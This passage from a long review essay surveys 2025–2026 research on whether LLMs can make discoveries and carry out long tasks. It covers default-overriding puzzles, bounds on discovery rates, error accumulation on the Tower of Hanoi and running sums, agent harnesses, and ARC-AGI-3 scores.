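Even if Einstein reached his principle by imagining sensations, other discoveries may not require that. *Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) defends a narrow version of this reply. It considers cases where someone proposes that two structures from different fields are the same object and specifies exactly which part of one corresponds to which part of the other, a match that a good diagram can reveal.

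In Farmer's example, a model received a figure from a theory about the lasting effects of gravitational waves. It proposed that the theory's central mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, then verified the equivalence. Farmer doesn't claim that one episode shows a general ability, and he has proposed a benchmark to look for more cases. One real case would refute a claim that no LLM can do this, but inventing the equivalence principle could still be much harder than matching two existing pieces of mathematics.

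*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two examples that count against the idea that each new principle requires a physical thought experiment. The first is Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. Balani and Panda say that he was trying to avoid an implication of classical physics, that a hot object radiates infinite energy, and that he needed no imagined sensations to do so. The second comes from a reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a mostly deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. But Feynman already knew the equations he was trying to reach, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, when Einstein published them. Planck and Feynman also had bodies and had spent their lives among falling objects, so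 their examples can't show what a system that has never had a body could do.

Balani and Panda's own explanation also relies on fixed weights. They think a system gives up a basic rule only if keeping it starts to take too much effort, and that an LLM spends the same effort on a wrong answer as on a right one. They prove that the spread of a model's next-token probabilities depends only on its weights, a sampling setting and the context, whether or not the answer is true. They also cite tests in which a Llama model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while this spread hardly changed. This is worrying because the probabilities of this older model gave almost no sign that its accuracy had fallen.

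The theorem shows much less than they want it to, because the context changes when something goes wrong. An agent whose test fails receives an error message and generates more tokens until the test passes, so errors increase its energy use, at least when something detects them. Their history is also doubtful, because they write that Planck had no dataset to compress but also that he already had a formula that fitted the available data.

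### A test that rules out the usual answer

An experiment can test whether LLMs can abandon a familiar answer. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) built 259 puzzles. Each has a natural default answer that the rules exclude and exactly one correct alternative, apart from the choice of names.

In the simplest puzzle, a hidden set lies between two known sets of one element each, with arrows leading in and out. The model has to fill in the hidden set, and the default is to give it one element too. But the set must also have an operation that moves at least one element, puts everything back when applied twice and leaves the arrows unchanged. The element that the incoming arrow points to therefore has to stay in place, and at least two others must swap. Since the hidden set can have at most three elements, the only solution is one element that stays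 and two that swap.

Shi and colleagues first removed the rules that excluded the default answer, to check that the models preferred it. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the default in 106 of 108 calls. With the rules restored, the three models found the correct alternative in 159 of 162 calls. They also passed all 54 control tests, in which different rules made the default correct. Across all fourteen models, only one of 13,300 answers gave the excluded default.

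Models that avoided the default didn't always find the right answer. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answered without writing out any working, broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 attempts. The eight open models that wrote out their working broke one in 81 of 9,664, though about a third of their attempts ran out of space. When Shi and colleagues gave four models 50% more space, correct answers roughly doubled, from 177 to 353 out of 432. Overriding a default seems to depend heavily on having space to work.

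These results are strong evidence against the idea that an LLM can only return the most typical answer. But the puzzles aren't hard for a computer, since a simple exhaustive search took at most 2.1 seconds on the six where Shi and colleagues timed it. Shi and colleagues also gave the models a great deal of help. They supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, told the models there was a problem to solve and graded their answers immediately. Einstein had to propose the constraint himself and had no answer key. Zahavy accepts that an LLM could work out the consequences of the equivalence principle if someone supplied it, so he could accept all 159 correct answers without giving up his argument.

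Models have done worse on tests closer to everyday knowledge. Shi and colleagues cite a benchmark by Cooper and Velasquez in which a model must find a hypothesis that overrides a default without disrupting unrelated expectations. Leading models did far worse on it than a rule-based program. Balani and Panda cite Sun and Saparov's 2025 finding that models propose good hypotheses about simple invented worlds but get much worse as the worlds become more complex. In these tests, too, the test designers chose what the models had to explain.

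### More than one way to have a new idea

Zahavy's proposal about simulated worlds is meant for physics, and he says little about mathematics. Gangloff (2026) argues in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* that mathematicians have reached new concepts by at least four routes, and that ability in one probably doesn't carry over to the others.

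| Route | Historical example | Within reach of current systems, according to Gangloff | Out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formalizing a practice | Turing turned a clerk following rules into a mathematical machine | Judging a proposed formalization by what follows from it | Seeing that the practice is worth formalizing |
| Borrowing from science | Kolmogorov and Sinai used entropy, from physics, to classify abstract systems | Little as yet; better world models might help | Extracting a new concept from physical understanding |
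| Solving a problem | Galois used groups of permutations to explain which equations are solvable by formula | Finding an example or counterexample | Inventing a new kind of object |
| Joining distant fields | A 2021 AI system found a correlation between two descriptions of knots, and mathematicians found the theorem behind it | Spotting a link between known quantities | Building a connection where none exists |

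Gangloff thinks the same obstacle recurs throughout. Current systems recombine what they know and search among candidates of a type that someone has specified. More computing power makes that search more thorough but doesn't add a new type. He calls this view a bet based on the pattern of results so far, and says he would lose it as soon as a system proposed a new category of object that later proved valuable.

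This describes DeepMind's AlphaEvolve well, since its users specify what counts as a solution. It fits an LLM writing freely less well, because nobody has to tell the LLM what type of object to define. Gangloff also concedes that every new definition is built from existing pieces, as Galois's groups were. If so, recombination could in principle reach any of them, and the obstacle is finding and recognizing a good one among countless useless ones. His argument therefore better supports the claim that this takes too much searching than the claim that it is impossible. He also wrote in August, before an LLM helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is a claim about infinitely many numbers and can't be proved by finding one example.

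### Discoveries and false statements

An LLM gives a nonzero probability to every sequence of tokens, so it could in principle output any axiom that someone could write down. In practice, discovery depends on how much probability the model gives to new truths and how much it gives to new falsehoods. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) derives a relation between these two probabilities.

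The argument starts from an old statistical result about rare things. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of training documents whose statement appears only once, μ, estimates the chance that a further document would contain a new statement. A model whose probabilities match the real frequencies must therefore assign a total probability of about μ to statements absent from its training data.

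In 2024 Kalai and Vempala had used this to explain why LLMs make things up. They assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly everything new that the model outputs is false, and discovery is practically impossible for any learning method. Uzunoglu and colleagues replaced this assumption with a frontier of plausible candidates, each of which has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. If γ is the average probability for the candidates a model actually outputs, then

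expected discoveries / expected false candidates = γ / (1 − γ).

A model whose candidate discoveries are true one time in ten will output, on average, nine false ones for every true one. This follows almost directly from the definition of an average, and it holds for any learning method. A scientist whose conjectures have a 10% chance of being true will also be wrong nine times out of ten.

The other result limits the share of outputs that are discoveries. Leaving out small correction terms, it lies between

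α(1 − ρ)(μ − CE) and β(μ + CE),

where CE is the calibration error, meaning how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies, and ρ is the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. For example, take μ = 0.2, CE = 0.02, α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5. Between 0.45% and 6.6% of outputs should then be discoveries.

The derivation assumes that each training document makes one statement and that all of them are true, neither of which is true of web text. It also assumes that the model's probabilities don't lump frontier candidates together with known facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate. The upper limit also rises with the calibration error, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, not for matching how often statements appear in documents. The limit may therefore have little relevance to today's leading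 models.

The experiments tested a simpler prediction, that training on more one-off examples leads to more discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two small open models to propose the formula of a material from its elements, its desired properties and a partial description of its crystal structure. They tested the models on materials added to a database after the training data ended. In a second task, the models proposed an edit to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity. In both tasks, the models found more of the recorded answers as the share of one-off examples rose. The effect remained when the researchers kept the number of different chemical systems in the training set the same. When they tested one model on held-out materials from the same database snapshot as its training data, its false proposals increased along with its discoveries.

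The effect disappeared when the model trained on the same examples three or five times instead of once. This could be a problem for continual learning, where a model may have only a few new experiences to train on. The tasks were also very different from Einstein's jump. The models were filling in an answer of a known type that other people had already recorded, so the experiments test the kind of search that Gangloff thinks LLMs can do.

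The formula for the exchange rate applies to a model's output before anyone checks it. A checker can't improve the candidates, but it can reject the false ones, and the time needed to find a true one then depends mostly on how long each check takes. If one candidate in a hundred is true, finding it takes about a hundred checks on average. A proof checker might do that in an afternoon, while a laboratory that needs a month for each candidate would take more than eight years.

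## Controlled experiments on carrying out many steps

When an LLM fails at a long task, it may have lacked a fact, followed a bad plan or made a mistake while carrying out a good one. To measure only mistakes in carrying out a plan, researchers give a model the facts and the plan, choose steps it can easily do one at a time, and count how many it gets right in a row.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone in 2025, using a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the number, add it to the running total and answer with the new total. If the first two words are "table" (40) and "chair" (−15), the right answers are 40 and then 25. The researchers supplied both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model could only go wrong in execution.

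The experiments used open models of several sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. The models had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones that did equally well on the first turn.

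A constant error rate could produce this pattern. To check, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. At a constant error rate this score would have stayed level, but it fell as the turns went on, so LeCun's formula was too optimistic for these models.

### Self-conditioning

Accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it contained more and more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

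When the whole history was correct, most models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. The largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed almost perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in the largest models. Since the number of turns was the same each time, the errors must have caused this drop. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this self-conditioning comes from pretraining, since the likely continuation of a history full of mistakes may be another mistake.

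The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reinforcement learning had trained to write out their working. Their accuracy at turn 100 did not fall even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the training rewarded correct answers instead of likely ones. But the software also deleted the working from earlier turns, which may have weakened the influence of those turns, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its working did not remove the effect. Telling models to recheck earlier totals didn't either, since some used up their context and others made new errors while rechecking. Deleting old turns helped, but only because a model can continue this task from the last total alone, which is rarely possible in real work.

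Models could also do many more steps in one answer when they wrote out their working. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. Among models that did write it out, the 2025 scores were 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. All these models are now several generations old. The 18-fold spread among models released in the same year suggests that one model's limit is weak evidence of what LLMs in general can do.

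Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning outside controlled experiments by reading annotated records of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks. They estimate that agents kept repeating or building on their own earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop). They caution that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks. The percentages show how common the pattern is, but not how often self-conditioning caused it, because the researchers didn't plant errors and compare the results. An agent may repeat a useless search because it has no better idea, and might have done so without the earlier failures in its context.

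### Apple's puzzles

A few months earlier, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from failures on long tasks. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

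Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. At seven or eight disks the models' accuracy began to collapse, and on larger puzzles it fell to zero. Near the collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm to follow made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that these models may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalizes.

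Small random errors could make accuracy collapse suddenly even if a model still understands the puzzle, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. With 99% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect solution is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven and 0.6% for nine. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labeled in random order so that a memorized solution wouldn't help. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors. Such errors can't fully explain the collapse, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

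Lawsen (2025) objected within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, pointing out that some of Apple's puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three, but Apple had scored those cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short, and cited one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program instead of a list of moves, several models solved the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves, but Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

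Shojaee and colleagues then removed the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They were right that output limits don't explain the remaining failures. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, and stopping early to limit output would not explain an illegal move.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Hanoi moves at a time, restarting it from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing they used only solvable cases, and the same model solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat that holds three. The larger boat makes the crossing easy however many pairs there are, while very few sequences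 of moves work with the smaller one. Models therefore fail at River Crossing mostly because they don't find a plan. The models in Apple's study failed with only three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves, probably too few for small slips to explain the failure.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model without the reasoning training of the models Apple tested. It called the model separately for every move, giving it the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The calls left out all earlier moves, so earlier errors could not accumulate in the context.

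The model still made roughly one error per thousand moves, so the harness put each move to a vote. It requested at least three answers and kept asking until one was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose that an answer is right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

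If p = 0.999, the wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion moves, so the chance of an error anywhere in the puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, a perfect run would be practically impossible.

Repeated mistakes, which would defeat the voting, were rare. In two trial runs over 10,000 moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that the model got wrong both times. They noticed that very long or badly formatted answers were often wrong, so they had the harness discard these instead of repairing them. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting. Sinha and colleagues had found that voting barely helped on their running-sum task, perhaps because their model, which answered without working, tended to repeat its errors.

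The million-move run shows that a system made of error-prone LLM calls does not necessarily fail when a task is long enough. But it succeeded mainly because of the harness. The model handled only one move at a time, and people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues admit that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. Their method needs steps small enough that the model's most likely answer is the right one, and they leave open how to find such steps in other tasks.

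When each step is isolated, a model call receives only the current position, so it can't detect an earlier mistake if that position is legal. *LEAD* (2026), which tests isolated steps on the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, calls this problem the no-recovery bottleneck. Meyerson and colleagues avoided it by making errors so rare that the system never had to recover from one.

### Newer models, with and without code

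Newer models still fail in these ways when they have to do everything in text. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and other models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and reports that performance collapses sharply as solutions get longer.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave two later models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, a task they could not have memorized. A hidden rule turns a string of bits into a 0 or a 1. The rule is a list of terms, and a term is true if its own switch bit and three other bits are all 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms are true. The model receives the first terms of the list and 32 examples, and has to work out which of 220 possible sets of three bits the next term uses.

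The model must first work out which known terms are true in each example and cancel their effect. About half of the switches are on, so 15 known terms require about 240 small checks and 255 require about 4,000. Koplow and colleagues ran both models at high reasoning effort, with and without the ability to run code.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, text only | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, text only | Opus 4.8, with code |
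| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Once the task required thousands of checks, both models did little better than guessing with text alone. With code, they could describe the method once and let the computer do the checks. A follow-up test on two small Qwen3 models showed that the benefit came from running the code. Koplow and colleagues let each model solve one step with a program and left that program in the context. They then asked for the next step without letting the model run any code, and accuracy was close to chance.

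Shojaee and colleagues had not allowed tools. They compared this to an exam in which students must integrate by hand so that the teacher can see what they understand. This rule is sensible for studying what a network can do unaided, but wrong for judging whether LLM agents can do long tasks, because agents normally have a computer. However, code doesn't help with steps that nobody can write a program for, such as deciding whether a customer's complaint is justified.

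### Keeping track of the state

All these tasks are artificial, and in most of them the plan was given or simple. In real work an agent has to discover the steps, several routes may be correct, and some mistakes can be undone. None of these tests can measure how often an agent would choose a bad plan. Some also make models look worse than they would in practice. Sinha and colleagues, for example, counted a run as failed after one error even if the model later corrected it. They call success at their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, though "necessary" is too strong for an agent that could add up the numbers with a line of code.

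Real tasks, like the running sum, do require the agent to keep an accurate record of where things stand. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied how such a record goes wrong. Qwen3-8B, answering without writing out its reasoning, had to number each entry in a ledger of 400. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then secretly raised the number in one of the model's own earlier lines by ten. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new mistakes and still added one correctly at every step.

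Irrelevant text also caused errors. When Serval put a block of it before each entry, the model lost count in all 20 runs. In a shorter test of 200 entries with similar blocks, it lost count in 15 of 20 runs. Adding the correct count before every entry eliminated the errors, while adding neutral text of the same length left errors in 19 runs. The effect of a single reminder after the first error often didn't last. These results come from one small model and a trivial counting task, and the reminders came from a program that already knew the correct count, whereas a real harness would need a source for that information.

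*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Alibaba that divides the work among three roles, usually all played by the same model. A manager keeps the record of the task and writes the next subtask, including how to tell when it is done. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context. An auditor, which can look at files and screens but not change them, then checks what happened. The manager marks something as complete only if the auditor found evidence for it, whatever the executor reported. The harness then discards the executor's history, so a false belief carries over to later subtasks only if the auditor fails to catch it.

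In August 2026 Ma and colleagues compared their system with the standard Claude Code harness, using the model Qwen 3.7-Plus. Their system raised the share of tasks completed from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks combine graphical programs with the command line, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 also improved, from 20.0% to 34.3% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks.

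Because each comparison used the same model, the gains came from the harness. It is unclear how much was due to better records, since a system with a manager and an auditor also does more computation. The results also don't show that Qwen 3.7-Plus is better than the models with lower published scores on WeaveBench, because Ma and colleagues gave their agents administrator rights and the published tests did not. An auditor that runs on the same model as the executor may overlook the same mistakes. On the full OSWorld 2.0, the system raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's score from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three to nine of the 108 tasks.

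## Tests in unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

In most experiments on long tasks, researchers gave the models the rules in advance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It therefore tests the claim that LLMs can't learn something new from a little experience. When the nonprofit ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

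### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the tests and co-founded ARC Prize, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer with enough data can produce skill at almost any single task. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

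Chollet rated the LLMs of the early 2020s very low by that measure. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he described such a model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing, one of which it retrieves and runs when prompted. He thought such a model could reach any level of skill on tasks its training data covered, but that it "cannot adapt to novelty or pick up new skills on the fly".

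His first test, ARC-AGI-1, uses puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after the same transformation, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and Willison (2024) quoted Chollet as saying, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but requires more reasoning, so people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The best commercial model scored 37.6% on it in December 2025, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

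### How the games work

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A player needs only basic ideas that everyone has, for example that objects persist and can collide. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

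In a game called cd82, the player sees a container and, in the top-left corner, a small pattern. One key rotates the container and another applies paint to it. The player has to notice that the rotation determines which side gets the paint, and guess that the pattern in the corner is a target to reproduce. After that, planning is easy because the player only has to rotate the container the right way and then apply the paint. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels.

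ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a center in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and were prompted to finish after 20 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed this up as "Humans score 100%", which is misleading because a typical person does not win every game. The counts for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* range from two wins in 14 attempts to ten in ten. Across all 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

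The score depends on action efficiency, meaning how few actions a player needs compared with people. If h is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and a is the number the model used, then

level score = (h/a)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as the median gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%, though in practice ARC Prize stops a model at five times the median to save money. A model that beats the median can score slightly above 100% on a level, which makes up for a weaker level in the same game. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched the median on the first three levels of a six-level game and then got stuck would score 29%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one.

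Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 others, which it calls semi-private because the games have to pass through the companies' servers. It reserves another 55 for its competition and shows them to almost nobody. The scores below are from the semi-private set unless stated otherwise.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

The launch announcement gave frontier AI's score as 0.26%. According to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*, that was GPT-5.4's score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%.

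In May GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their runs to find out why they scored so low. In a game called cd82, Opus had noted by its fourth move that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 treated the same game as a simulation of falling sand, and it mistook a different game for the arcade game Breakout. Opus won the first level of another game, ka59, while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

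These are failures to learn from experience, and in May they supported the critics' view. Then the scores rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and two weeks later ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that model. On September 2, ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### What the model remembers between moves

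ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In July OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly in the official harness (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest turns. Each screen takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see no more than about 40 earlier screens.

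OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarized old turns instead of deleting them, a method called compaction. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

ARC Prize now also tests models in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features each company designed for its own models. ARC Prize reports the results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

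| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

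Astra did better at the lowest setting with its memory intact than at the highest setting without it. It also cost less with its memory intact, because it did not have to keep repeating earlier reasoning.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in two months, and it can't be due to the Provider Adapter.

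A harness can also contain so much human strategy that the score is a poor measure of the model's own ability. Before the launch, ARC Prize saw a harness built at Duke University raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the score stayed at 0%. Chollet therefore rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's two settings meet that condition, since OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and its coding agent.

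The 99.9% is therefore the more relevant score for the claim that LLMs can't learn from a little experience. Agents in ordinary use keep their reasoning, and a person who forgot their thoughts after every move would play badly too. The lower score still matters for the dispute about continual learning. When Astra had to rely on notes, it lost more than a third of the available score, in games that people attempt for a median of seven minutes. Sutton would expect that, because he doubts that notes can hold enough of what an agent learns. But the Provider Adapter also replaces old material with a summary when a game gets long, and Astra still scored almost 100% with it. The weights stayed fixed in both harnesses, so everything Astra learned about a game was in its context.

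### Fewer moves than people, at a higher price

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had predicted that people would keep using fewer actions than AI, because even a model that solved a game would need much more exploration first. Programs that try moves more or less blindly do still need much more exploration. But ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

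The median leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, so on the hardest levels Astra was compared with the better players. But the comparison favors the model in one respect, because testers earned a bonus for finishing a game but nothing for saving moves. They had little reason to think hard when they could press a key and see what happened. The models weren't told how ARC Prize would score them either, but they reason before each move by default.

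Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. If people finish 42% of the games they attempt, as they did with the public games, each finished game costs about $35. Astra was roughly ten times as expensive as a person. This gives some support to the view that large language models are a dead end because they cost too much, though a tenfold difference is small for a technology whose prices have been falling quickly.

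ARC Prize estimates that a tester's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session. Comparing that figure with OpenAI's price makes the gap look far larger, but this exaggerates the difference because the price also covers chips, buildings and staff. A fair comparison would need Astra's energy use, which OpenAI has not published.

### The rules Astra wrote down

Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand that nobody had given it. In one game, where the player lengthens and shortens colored mechanisms, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 are colors. In another game it recorded the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing in one short line. It also listed the coordinates of each control beside what the control did. In July, Claude Opus 5 had already written equations for the reflections in one game, according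 to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It added a second when it encountered combat, a third to handle patrolling guards, and a fourth to compare the predicted state of the game with what appeared on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so their results can't be fairly compared with Astra's in this run.

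LeCun says LLMs lack a world model and "absolutely cannot" predict the results of their actions. In the maze game, Astra built a program that predicts the results of actions, and another to catch its mistakes. It also won levels in about half as many moves as a typical successful player, and it is hard to see how it could do that without predicting what most of its moves would do. This is evidence that its notes and programs don't just look like understanding. So LeCun's statement is false in these games. They don't show whether the same ability extends to the physical world, which is what he mostly cares about.

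### Could the models have practiced?

Chollet thinks companies raised their scores on ARC-AGI-2 partly by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. He called this "preemptive brute forcing" in a *Fast Company* interview quoted in a post in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. A model invents the puzzles, and the developer trains it on its own correct solutions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives some evidence that the puzzles were in the training data. ARC puzzles represent each color by a number. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly wrote that 3 meant green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colors.

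Chollet expected companies to do the same for ARC-AGI-3, at greater expense. Inventing a game takes more work than inventing a grid puzzle, but a company could still generate many games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the harness settings don't specifically target the benchmark, but this doesn't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

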